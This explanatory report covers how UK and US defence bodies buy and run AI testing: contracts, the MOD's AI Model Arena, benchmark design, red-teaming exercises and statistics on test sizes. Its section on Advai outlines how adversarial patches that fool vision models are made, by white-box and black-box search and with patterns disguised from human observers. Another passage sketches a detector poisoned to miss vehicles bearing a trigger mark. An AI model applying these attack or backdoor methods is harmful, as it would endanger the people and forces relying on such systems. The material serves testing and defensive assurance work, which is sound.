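In January 2026 DSIT announced a £348,959 order with the research institute RAND Europe (DSIT, 2026). It had six months to develop methods for identifying and monitoring the risks of putting advanced AI into critical national infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Both this order and the AI Passport appear on Contracts Finder, another government website, under a label that covers "a mini-competition or direct purchase". The notices don't give the number of bids, so a reader can't tell how many rivals, if any, Deloitte and RAND Europe had.

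AISI had considered a framework agreement, which fixes terms with a group of chosen suppliers so that a buyer can order later jobs from them. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), which uses the institute's earlier name, set out a three-year plan worth an estimated £19.5 million. It invited interest from firms that could work in areas including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, red teaming, persuasion and autonomous systems. Suppliers would have to protect sensitive official material, and a framework would let DSIT settle those security terms once. DSIT expected to publish the tender in May 2025 but did not have to go ahead. AISI was still using a purchasing system when it chose RAND Europe in December 2025.

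The newest route makes the test part of the competition. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* invited suppliers to submit computer vision models for autonomous drone swarms. Firms had to join a dynamic market, which the 2023 Act introduced to replace the dynamic purchasing system. The ministry said it would judge them on how well their models detected military objects, not on written proposals alone. The procurement company Stotles gives a value of £2.5 million in its copy of the *UK4 Notice*. The first two stages were due to run from 16 September to 30 October, with a third in early 2027.

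### The £17.5 million contract in five lots

In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence awarded a £17.5 million contract for AI support after a competition that drew 49 tenders. The ministry's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) describes a restricted procedure, in which bidders complete a questionnaire and the buyer invites selected bidders to submit full tenders. The process ran from 30 September to 5 December. After a ten-day standstill, which gives losing bidders time to challenge a decision, the ministry entered into the contract on 16 December.

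It split the work into five lots, each with a different winner:

- **AI data and technology:** Capgemini
- **AI assurance:** Deloitte
- **Generative AI:** Applied Data Science Partners
- **Battlespace advantage:** Rowden Technologies
- **Data science:** Advai, a British company that specialises in testing AI

A general consultancy won the assurance lot, while Advai, an assurance specialist, won the data science lot. The ministry didn't publish scores or say which firms bid for which lot, so outsiders can't tell whether Advai lost the assurance lot or didn't bid for it. The five lots attracted 49 tenders, an average of nearly ten each, but some lots may have attracted far more than others.

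The AI assurance lot may not involve any testing. In an earlier notice, the Defence AI Centre (2025) asked for "technical client-side support", which means specialists who help the buyer run its own programmes. For the first four lots, DAIC wanted people to lead the themes, among other roles. Deloitte might therefore help DAIC write guidance, plan tests or review suppliers' evidence without ever running a model. £17.5 million is the wrong figure to quote for the ministry's spending on AI testing, or even on AI assurance.

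The ministry published only the total value, so the share for assurance is unknown. If the lots were equal, each would be worth £3.5 million. The ministry did not list deliverables for any lot. The type of contract is also unclear, because officials ticked the box for a framework agreement but their note describes "Single Supplier Contract(s)". If it is a framework, the total may overstate what the ministry will spend, since a framework's value is often a ceiling that the buyer may never reach.

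The form lists price as the only award criterion, but officials may have left that field at its default setting. They gave the number of an earlier notice as "2010/S 123-123456", which looks like a placeholder. The bid pack that the ministry issued to suppliers could also have contained detailed quality criteria. Choosing advisers on assurance by price alone would be worrying, since a cheap adviser who misses a flaw in a test could cost the ministry far more later.

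### QinetiQ's long-term testing agreement

The largest contract in this field, the Long-Term Partnering Agreement, covers military testing in general rather than AI specifically. QinetiQ, a British defence company, has run the MOD's main test sites under the agreement since 2003. The work takes place at 16 sites and includes missile firings, test pilot training and trials against simulated threats, according to the UK government's *Major £1.5 billion defence contract with British firm ensures world-class equipment testing*.

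The agreement was due to end in March 2028. The Ministry of Defence's *LTPA Extension* (2024) set out a plan to extend it to March 2033 for £1.5333 billion, without a new competition. Officials' main reasons were that the original contract included an option to extend and that the work was exempt from the defence procurement regulations because it involved classified information and security-cleared staff. They entered 7 December 2023 as the date of the contract, but stated in the same document that they had not yet awarded the extension. The government announced the extension in May 2025.

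QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025) also reports a further £166 million order for current investments in testing. It lists uncrewed systems, which could include drones that use AI, among the technologies that the company and the ministry will prepare to test. The test sites have already hosted Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft working with an autonomous one. Neither the company nor the ministry has said how much of the money will go to testing AI.

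The agreement still matters for testing the vehicle detector. A software firm can measure the detector's accuracy on recorded video, but someone eventually has to fly it over real vehicles in haze, with the radio link and the operator's screen. That requires airspace, a range and safety staff, which few AI companies have. QinetiQ and the ministry have promised to make it easier for smaller firms to use the agreement's services, which may be more useful to many testers than a contract of their own.

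By 2033 QinetiQ will have held the agreement for 30 years. Defence Equipment and Support, the ministry's purchasing organisation, plans a replacement that would run from April 2033 to 2043, with a possible extension to 2048. It expects to publish the tender in March 2029. It began asking industry for ideas in January with *Defence Test and Evaluation Service Future (DTES)(F)* (2026), and the Ministry of Defence followed in April with *Strategic Test & Evaluation Portfolio (STEP) UK2* (2026). The officials who write the new contract will have to guess what testing AI will involve in the 2040s, or leave room to change the contract later.

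### What the notices leave out

DSIT has shown that it can describe a sensitive job in useful detail. In June 2025 DSIT (2025) published a £999,600 order from SpecOpsInc, a company with a Seattle address, for cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attack and defence, and AISI wanted to see whether an AI agent could carry out a complete attack on a company's network. DSIT asked for these items:

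- specifications for the network and the tasks
- a working solution to each task, to prove that it was possible
- a program to grade the agent's attempts
- baselines from human testers, and an estimate of the expertise each task required

According to a copy of a similar notice on Stotles, the department asked Hack the Box for nearly the same things at a price of £590,500, this time for simulated attacks on critical infrastructure.

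DSIT published even the informative SpecOpsInc notice late, eight weeks after the contract ended on 30 April 2025. By then, a rival that thought the price too high or the specification flawed could have done nothing about it.

Another award took even longer to appear. In October 2024, DSIT hired a firm called Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities. The work finished in March 2025, but DSIT (2025) didn't publish the £2.3 million award until that October. The notice names the administrator but not the people who would build the evaluations, and it doesn't separate the administrator's fee from the money for evaluators. A search of AISI's contracts would therefore not identify AISI's testers.

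Some notices give too little detail to show what is being tested. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence (2026) published a notice for a £227,180 order from Logiq Consulting, under an existing framework agreement, for "Test Assurance Procurement". Logiq might be testing an AI system, a radio network or something else. Counts of public spending on AI testing will be rough as long as buyers use descriptions this vague, because searches will miss some contracts and include others that have little to do with testing.

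Some of the secrecy is justified. If the MOD published the exact conditions of a planned detector test, an enemy could learn where the ministry expected to use the system and what worried the ministry about it. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, so that later scores reflect memory instead of skill. DSIT told SpecOpsInc not to try the task details on any model with logging, probably for this reason.

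These reasons apply much more to the content of a test than to its price or type. DSIT announced that it was buying tasks, solutions and a grader, but didn't reveal any of the tasks. The MOD could similarly publish the value of its assurance lot, the number of bids for it and whether the winner will test systems or advise on them. This would also help suppliers, since Karner and colleagues found that firms struggle to work out what defence buyers want. A start-up deciding whether to hire three security-cleared engineers needs to know whether the ministry spends £1 million or £8 million on that kind of work.

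## How defence tests suppliers' models before buying

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) can now compare many suppliers' models before the ministry buys any of them. The AI Model Arena, announced in November 2025, is a platform on which up to 100 models attempt the same military task. DAIC developed it with the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests government money in security technology, and with Advai, the AI testing company that also holds one lot of the £17.5 million support contract. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) describes it as "demonstration by doing", in place of the proposals and sales demonstrations that officials usually judge.

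### From a use case to a shortlist

Each round starts with a use case, such as finding vehicles in drone video. In *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), Advai reports that it works with the customer to design tests that will produce the evidence officials need. For the vehicle detector, they would first have to agree on what counts as a vehicle.

Suppliers then submit trained models through a common API, a standard connection that lets one program send images to every model and collect the answers. *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025), from DSEI Gateway, the news service of a London defence exhibition, reports that the models will work with either open-source training data or data from the ministry. If the test images are public too, a model may score highly because it was trained on them.

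Every model takes the same tests. Software scores the answers and ranks the models on a live leaderboard, and suppliers receive feedback to improve their models. The ministry shortlists models in phases and passes the most promising to its innovation schemes, where procurement teams can investigate them further.

Shortlisted models are not yet approved for military use, and the UK Ministry of Defence says that "more comprehensive testing" will follow before deployment. In the same announcement, however, it promises that automated evaluation will eventually give the same insight as more intensive reviews, which would make the fuller tests unnecessary. That promise is harder to believe, because automated tests on recorded images can't show how a model behaves on a flying drone.

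Fawcett claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money, but doesn't give the prices or the length of the pilots in the comparison. A large increase in numbers is plausible because, once people have marked the footage, testing one more model takes little extra work. Reusing the footage also makes mistakes in the test design more serious, since badly marked images would distort the scores of all 100 models.

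### The four measures

The Arena scores models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Fawcett defines reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as the same in edge conditions, and security as the same in adversarial conditions, but does not define performance separately. The vehicle detector can illustrate all four, using invented numbers.

Performance is how well the model does its task. The detector might find 940 of 1,000 vehicles and raise 30 false alarms in an hour of video.

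Reliability is how steady that performance is in normal conditions. A detector that finds 94% of vehicles overall could find 99% of those on roads but only 74% of those on farm tracks. The average in the earlier assurance case hid poor results in haze in the same way.

Testers could measure robustness by adding haze or blur to clear footage in small steps and recording the point at which the detection rate collapses. Security tests add an opponent, such as someone who covers a van with a pattern designed to fool the model. Many researchers count resistance to such attacks as part of robustness too, so a buyer comparing reports from two firms should check how each one uses the word. Advai's definition of security is also narrower than the everyday one, because it doesn't cover failures such as a model sending its footage to the wrong server.

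The best model overall depends on how much weight officials give to each condition:

| Test condition | Detector A finds | Detector B finds |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 96% | 92% |
| Haze | 70% | 85% |
| Disguised vehicles | 20% | 60% |

If 95% of the vehicles on a mission appear in clear daylight and 5% in haze, Detector A finds about 95% of them and Detector B about 92%. If 80% appear in clear daylight, 15% in haze and 5% under a disguise, B finds about 89% and A about 88%. Such trade-offs are common. The OECD's *Advai assurance of computer vision AI in the security industry*, a case study in a catalogue of AI tools, lists one drawback as a possible loss of accuracy when resilience increases. The ministry does not appear to have published how the Arena weighs its four measures.

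### How public money built the tester

Advai's defence work began in 2020, when the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new technology for the Ministry of Defence, started paying the company to develop ways of fooling models that process images or language, and ways of defending them. Advai then worked with Dstl on physical adversarial patches, printable patterns that disrupt computer vision. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* (2025) quotes David Sully, Advai's chief executive, saying that a drone might mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle.

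There are two main ways to make such a patch. With white-box access, the tester can see the model's internal numbers. A typical program pastes a random pattern onto pictures of a van and calculates how a slight change to each dot would affect the model's confidence that it sees a vehicle. It changes the dots to lower that confidence, and repeats the process many times. The patch has to work from more than one angle, so the program looks for the pattern *p* that gives the lowest average value of

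*s*(*x*, *p*, *t*)

Here *s* is the model's vehicle score for picture *x* when the pattern appears under viewing condition *t*, such as a particular distance, angle or light. The tester then prints the pattern and photographs it on a real van, because a pattern that worked on a screen can fail when it is printed in ink or seen in sunlight.

With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's answers. The program can try many small changes and keep the ones that lower the score. The tester can also design the patch against a similar model and hope that it fools the target too. Sully told DASA that Advai can work both ways and can make its patterns resemble existing ones so that human observers don't notice them. DASA's case study is promotional, since it describes DASA's own investment, and it doesn't give the size of the grants or the success rate of the patches.

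Giving every model the same test may be unfair when the test uses patches. If Advai showed all 100 models a van disguised with the same pattern, a model might pass only because the pattern was designed to fool a different model. An enemy who obtained the winning detector would design a pattern to fool that detector. A fairer security test would give the attacker the same time and access for each model, and let the attacks differ.

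Advai also built a commercial business. *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (Carruthers, 2023) describes its assessment of an object detector for an unnamed client. Advai found imbalances in the data and vulnerabilities to adversarial attack. It recommended adding to the training data, handling edge cases better and securing the physical container that housed the AI.

Advai acknowledges in a case study published by the OECD, *Advai robustness assessment of a facial verification system against adversarial attacks*, that its attacks may not cover every real-world scenario, especially as methods evolve. The Arena's security scores have the same limit.

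The Arena's direct forerunner was a project for the Royal Navy with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works on public sector data problems. The UK Ministry of Defence says it first ran independent side-by-side tests of models from several suppliers in this project. The ministry describes the project in one sentence, without giving the task, the number of models or the results, so outsiders can't judge how well the method worked before DAIC adopted it.

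Advai now uses the government's online marketplace to offer benchmarking of AI suppliers, stress-testing of models and help with developing them. Defence research money helped create a tester that the ministry could not easily have found elsewhere in 2020, but Advai's several roles raise a question about its independence.

### What the Arena has delivered so far

*AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the Arena went live in March 2026, on the ministry's schedule. No scores, entrant numbers or purchases from its first months appear to have been published. The public record therefore shows that the ministry keeps using the platform, but not whether the platform picks better models than the older methods did.

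In September the Arena opened a competition for computer vision in drone swarms, reportedly worth £2.5 million. Its sponsor is TF RAID, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the ministry set up in June with £100 million to get AI into front-line use quickly. The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Because the sponsor is senior and has money, suppliers have some reason to think a good result could lead to an order.

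Suppliers had to register with both the Arena and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Commercial X Dynamic Market*, a purchasing route meant to help new products across the "valley of death", the gap between a promising prototype and a large order. The Ministry of Defence planned three stages:

1. From 16 September to 11 October, suppliers would submit models for testing on a first dataset.
2. From 14 to 30 October, the chosen suppliers would work with military users and develop their models on increasingly representative data. Evaluations would begin at the end of this stage.
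3. In early 2027, the successful suppliers would develop their models further and show whether they were suitable for continued work with the ministry.

The first two stages were only three days apart. Officials could hardly have reviewed dozens of models by hand in that time, so the timetable depended on automated scoring. The plan also used the less representative data first, so a model with mediocre results on that data could have been eliminated before anyone tried it on real military footage, where it might have excelled.

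The Arena's future beyond its next competition is uncertain. In the 2026 brief for CSIS, Cooke describes it as a working pilot without a permanent footing or a published forward plan, and recommends protected funding, more use cases and facilities for classified tests. Without such a plan, suppliers can't tell whether to prepare a model for next year's task.

In June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* set out a plan to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Covering any model and any supplier is more realistic than covering any task. A common API can accept models from many suppliers, but people have to prepare test data and define a correct answer for each new task.

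### Illustration: how many trials a low failure rate needs

The ministry might want to claim, with 95% confidence, that a detector makes a certain error less than 1% of the time. Most detectors miss at least 1% of vehicles, so a claim this strict would suit a rarer and more serious error, such as labelling an ambulance as a tank.

If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the model would have a 99% chance of passing each trial, and a chance of 0.99^*n* of passing *n* independent trials in a row. The testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

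*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 trials without an error, close to the 300 that the rough 3/*n* rule gives. To claim an error rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995 error-free trials, using the same formula with 0.999 in place of 0.99.

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. Even a model with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. The ministry could instead plan a test of 473 trials that allows one error, and a pass would support the same claim. It would have to fix the number of trials and allowed errors in advance, because testers who keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad models.

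The trials must also be independent, which images from a handful of convoys are not. Suppose a team takes 300 images, 20 from each of 15 drives. If the correlation between results within a drive is 0.5, the 300 images carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a claim that the error rate is below about 10%, not 1%.

### Illustration: the best of 100 equal models

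A leaderboard introduces another error. Imagine that 100 suppliers enter detectors that are all exactly 90% accurate, and that the Arena tests each on 500 images. Chance will still spread out their scores. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that spread, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.34 percentage points

The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, which puts the top score at about 93.4%. An exact calculation for counts out of 500 gives 93.2%. The winning supplier could truthfully advertise a score more than three points above the average, even though its model was no better than the other 99.

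Both figures assume that the models make their mistakes independently. In the Arena, all the models see the same images and will probably struggle with the same difficult ones, such as a blurred lorry. This narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. Repeated entries widen it, because a supplier that resubmits after each round of feedback gets more chances at a high score and may also start to fit its model to the quirks of the test.

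The ministry can correct for this by retesting the leading models on images that no supplier has seen or received feedback on. The model that won by luck would be expected to score 90% on 500 new images. The ministry should base its decision only on the second score.

A better model can also lose by chance. If one of the 100 detectors were truly 92% accurate and the other 99 were 90% accurate, the better one would finish alone in first place only about one time in six, but it would make the top 20 about three times in four. This is a good argument for the Arena's phased design, provided that the early phases let plenty of models through and each phase uses new images.

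### Realistic data and deliberate opponents

Running more trials does not make up for unrealistic ones. Realistic data takes a lot of people and equipment to collect, as Dstl found in 2023 when it wanted to help AI identify small boats and their occupants. The Royal Navy (2023) describes a five-day exercise across 18 miles of the Solent, the strait off southern England, in which 13 vessels imitated convoys, attacks and beach landings. It took about 130 personnel, several drones, a light aircraft and more than 50 cameras and sensors, which is more than a software company could assemble alone. The ministry has since run a larger trial with land, sea and air equipment to gather data for developing and validating AI (*Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*).

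Actors in boats know they are taking part in an exercise, so footage from a war is more realistic. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine has opened battlefield data to British companies developing AI for drones. That data could improve the vehicle detector, but it comes from one war, with its own terrain, weather and vehicles. If suppliers train on the footage, testers need to keep some of it back for testing or find another source.

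The calculations above assume that inputs arrive at random, but an enemy can choose them. Suppose an enemy has poisoned a detector to miss vans with the roof mark, which occurs by chance on one van in 100,000. A test of 299 random vans has only about a 0.3% chance of including a marked one, so the testers could correctly report an error rate below 1%. The enemy can then paint the mark on every van they own, and the detector will miss them all.

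A security score should come with a record of what the attackers tried, how long they had and what they could see of the model. Forty hours of failed black-box attacks show little about how the model would withstand an opponent with more time or better access.

### From a model to a whole system

A commander depends on a complete system, of which the model is one component. To warn a convoy about a hidden lorry, the camera must capture it clearly, the radio link must deliver the picture in time, the detector must find the lorry, and an analyst must notice the alert. Suppose these steps succeed 95%, 97%, 94% and 90% of the time, and fail independently of one another. The whole chain works in

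0.95 × 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.90 ≈ 78% of cases

A detector with an excellent score in the Arena could therefore be part of a system that misses more than a fifth of the vehicles. The ministry might gain more from a clearer alert on the analyst's screen than from a better model. Some steps will also fail together, as when haze blurs the picture and confuses the detector, so a team can't always predict the system's result by testing each part separately and multiplying the success rates.

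Integration may also change the model itself. Engineers may store its internal numbers less precisely so that it fits on a drone's small processor, and this can alter its answers. The drone's vibration can degrade the video, and a weak radio link may force the software to compress it. Testers who ran the original model on clean recordings would therefore have tested a slightly different system from the one the army uses.

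A model's blind spots matter more in a swarm, the subject of the September competition, because every drone running that model shares them. A patch that hides a lorry from one drone could hide it from all ten in a swarm, and the extra drones would then add very little protection. If each drone missed the lorry 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be one in ten billion. Testers would have to fly several drones at the same disguised target to find out how often they miss it together.

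People can also change what a system does after it has passed its tests. Hogan Lovells illustrates this with a fictional product, Raven Assist, which sorts sensor data for analysts. A contractor feeds its output into another system, and some of that output later informs a decision about where to send a drone. An evaluation of Raven Assist as a sorting tool would not have covered that use. The lawyers expect the Arena to expose some problems earlier, but argue that no test before deployment can settle the questions that arise once several groups rely on a tool.

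Tests of the whole system are slow and expensive. At eight independent missions a day, a range would need 38 days to fly 299 missions without a failure, and more than a year to fly 2,995. The ministry can instead run thousands of images through the model, then connect it to the real processor and radio in a laboratory, and use flights only for what must be tested in the air.

The September competition goes some way towards this, because the Ministry of Defence offers suppliers feedback from live exercises. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes related work with the Army, in which scientists help soldiers to evaluate drones and are developing a computer vision system called ANVIL. The Arena still has no process for using its scores to monitor systems in service. In the CSIS brief, Cooke proposes that DAIC enter those scores in each model's card and risk assessment,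 so that a fall below the original result in service would trigger a new evaluation. For the vehicle detector, the original tests should cover the complete drone as well as the model, because the people monitoring it in service will need a comparable result.

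## How the Pentagon contracts out the testing of language models

In 2022 the US Department of Defense approved 79 firms at once to test its AI. Its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), a forerunner of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), gave blanket purchase agreements to 44 small businesses and 35 large ones. These agreements work much like British framework agreements. JAIC wanted the firms to develop evaluation criteria, performance measures, standards and tools for automated testing.

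Each agreement had a ceiling of up to $15 million. If all 79 firms had reached it, they would have earned $1.185 billion, but Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gave an overall ceiling of just over $249 million when officials first asked for bids. The $15 million therefore limited one firm's orders and was not a spending commitment. Demarest (2024), a reporter for the defence news site C4ISRNET, wrote that the San Francisco company Scale AI had won "a nearly $250 million contract" from JAIC in 2022. That figure is probably the ceiling that all the firms shared.

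JAIC made these agreements before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year or so, military staff wanted to use language models, and CDAO needed a way to test them.

### Scale AI's contract of February 2024

In February 2024 CDAO hired Scale AI for one year to create a framework for testing large language models. The main product would be benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Scale AI promised to base them on military work, such as organising the findings of after-action reports, in which units record what went well or badly in an exercise or operation. It also promised "real-time feedback for warfighters" and a way to collect users' opinions of the models. Demarest notes that the announcement gave no price.

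DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* describes the plan most fully. Defence department staff would help write prompts and good answers to them, and several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one from a competent person in the military. Scale would keep this material out of the models' training data, run existing models on it and record the results in model cards. Officials wanted to automate as much as possible so that they could quickly get a rough idea of each new model's strengths and weaknesses. Eventually, a model in service would alert CDAO when people started using it for work outside the areas that testers had covered.

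### How to build a military benchmark

Suppose an army brigade wants a language model to read after-action reports and list the main lessons. The test designers first collect reports that no developer has seen. In one, a bridge arrived 40 minutes late at a river crossing because two units had set their radios to different frequencies. A generator also failed that morning, but this delayed nobody.

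An officer who knows bridging then writes a reference answer: the bridge was late because of the radio settings, and units should check frequencies before they move. A second officer reviews it, and a third settles any disagreement. This work is slow and expensive, and the designers have to repeat it for every report.

Next, the testers run the models. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) lists choices that influence the answers, including the "temperature", which controls how random the model's wording is, and whether the prompt contains worked examples. Testers need to use the same choices for every model, or explain why not. Otherwise one supplier might beat another only because its model was given a better prompt. Testers also need to run each task several times because the answers vary.

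Scoring is the hardest step. A model might write a fluent summary that wrongly blames the generator for the delay. Software that counts the words shared by the summary and the reference answer would still give it a high mark, because most of the words match. An expert could instead follow a marking scheme that gives one point for the delay, two for its cause and one for the remedy, and deducts points for invented facts. Using a second language model to apply the scheme costs far less, but it may make the same mistakes as the model being tested, so people still have to check a sample of its marks.

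Human graders also disagree. Imagine that two officers each judge 100 summaries as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 75, both reject 5, and split the other 20 evenly, so each accepts 85 in total. They agree 80% of the time, which sounds good. But two officers who each accepted 85 summaries at random would agree in about

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of cases

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

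(0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.22, a model's score would depend heavily on which officer marked it. The designers would have to find out why the officers differ (perhaps one of them ignores missing remedies), rewrite the marking scheme and mark the summaries again.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this trouble. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a public benchmark, has 519 of them in twelve categories, drawn from American military doctrine on subjects such as ethical conduct and the rules of engagement. Its developers tested 21 models and found large differences in how well the models followed the doctrine. Software can mark these tests in seconds. However, a model that picks the correct rule might still fail to apply it when drafting a plan, and a multiple-choice test reveals little about the quality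 of a model's summaries.

### How benchmarks go wrong

Some tasks have more than one good answer. One experienced officer might think the main lesson of the river crossing concerns the radio settings, while another thinks it is the lack of a spare bridge. A benchmark that accepts only the first answer penalises a model for reasonably giving the second. The designers could accept several answers or drop the report, but dropping every report that divides the experts would make the test easier than the brigade's real work.

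Test questions can also leak into training data. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a test's questions without having seen them, but one question in five was in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 76%, and the result doesn't show why. Public benchmarks are especially exposed. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents a defence benchmark built from doctrine and defence news, which developers can also collect for training. Scale's plan to withhold its questions is a good defence as long as they stay secret, but if testers send them to a model on its developer's own servers, the developer may keep a copy.

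Tests also become less useful as models improve. If 4% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 96%, and a model could score higher only by repeating some of the errors. The best models become hard to tell apart. On a test of 519 questions, a score of 96% has a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 97%, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. The designers then need harder questions, and scores on the new test aren't comparable with those on the old one.

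Lanus and colleagues list single overall scores among the main limits of current practice, because they can hide a weakness like the vehicle detector's poor performance in haze. Separate scores for each category would help, but they are much less precise. Splitting 519 questions across twelve categories leaves about 43 in each, and a model that answers 39 of 43 correctly could have a true rate anywhere from about 78% to 96%.

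*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decision-making scenarios and found that open-source models reasoned much worse when the terrain was complex or one side was far stronger. It also found that a model's reliability depended on how far engineers had compressed it to fit limited hardware.

### What the contract delivered

Scale and CDAO do not appear to have published any benchmark, score or model card from the 2024 contract. Ten months after the contract began, CDAO closed its task force on generative AI. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) still lists "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technology's problems and recommends placing test teams inside pilot projects, but it does not mention Scale's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* cites the collaboration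 as one of several early initiatives and urges the department to make benchmarks a formal part of its testing.

CDAO may be using the benchmarks on classified networks, so none of this proves that the contract failed. CDAO could still publish the number of tasks, how well the graders agreed and when the questions were last replaced.

Fast tests have since become more valuable to the Pentagon. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set in law. In May the department increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that it has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

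Testers could score a new model on a finished benchmark well within 30 days, but they would struggle to build a good benchmark for a new task in that time, because experts have to write and check the answers. One round of tests would not be enough either. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change constantly, although Lanus and colleagues associate models bought off the shelf with a one-time acceptance test.

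### From $100 million to $500 million

Scale's later agreements with CDAO are much larger, but they cover far more than testing. In September 2025, after two and a half years of prototype agreements, the company announced a five-year deal with a ceiling of $100 million (Harris, *From Prototype to Production*, 2025). Eight months later CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million. According to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), the deal is meant to help the Pentagon sift through data and make decisions.

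Military bodies can order four kinds of work, according to Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*:

- **Data preparation:** staff label images for training and testing computer vision models.
- **A generative AI platform:** government developers use it to adapt, test and run models on classified networks.
- **Donovan:** this software searches large collections of documents and helps intelligence analysts and commanders to make decisions. Collins (2025) describes it as a platform for AI agents.
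- **Engineering jobs:** Scale's engineers do short pieces of work on data or software for a particular mission.

Testing is one function of the second product and could be part of some of the other work. The two figures are not testing budgets, and neither Scale nor CDAO appears to have published the share that goes to testing. Under this arrangement, Scale both supplies and tests AI for the department.

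The deal is an other transaction agreement, a type of US government contract outside the ordinary purchasing rules. The department mainly uses these agreements for prototypes. US law allows the department to go on to production without another competition if it chose the supplier competitively and the prototype succeeded.

An army unit that wants help with its after-action reports can send its money to the central contracting office and open its own "project agreement" with Scale. The prices are already fixed, and the unit doesn't have to invite other bids. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) adds that CDAO can pay part of the cost.

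This saves the unit time, and a lower price negotiated for the whole department may save it money too. But it makes it hard for other companies to compete. If CDAO paid a quarter of the cost of a $2 million job, a rival would have to charge less than $1.5 million to cost the unit less. A British buyer using a dynamic purchasing system would normally have to invite bids for the same job.

### Crowdsourced red teaming and shared tools

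CDAO has published more about its red-teaming exercises than about Scale's benchmarks. In spring 2024 it held one that paid people who found faults. In January 2025 it announced the results of a second, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with military health bodies. More than 200 people, including clinicians, tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

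A crowd that includes doctors is likely to notice errors that a software tester would miss, such as a summary that leaves out a drug allergy. To calculate a failure rate from the 800 findings, CDAO would also need to know how many attempts found nothing, how many people reported the same fault and how many of the "potential" faults were real. The findings are more useful for building a benchmark, because testers can turn each confirmed fault into a question for the next model.

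The office also pays for testing tools that any military team can use. It began the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) in November 2022 with a call for prototypes to test models that detect or classify objects in images. *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (Bennet, 2022) lists language processing and performance monitoring among the issues then out of scope. JATIC is therefore better suited to the vehicle detector than to a chatbot.

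One of its tools looks for images that people may have labelled wrongly, and another produces standard test reports, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). The software company Kitware supplies a toolkit for testing robustness to natural changes in images, and another that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. Kitware has released both as open source, so a British tester could use them on the vehicle detector too. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* puts the value of its one-year second phase at $2.2 million.

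### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic trials of major weapons. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested equipment such as the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The armed services run the trials, while DOT&E checks that the trials are adequate and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

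On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and that the order left 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the latest count, 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026. The cyber assessment team was back to nine of its former ten posts, but the land warfare team had only five of its former 19.

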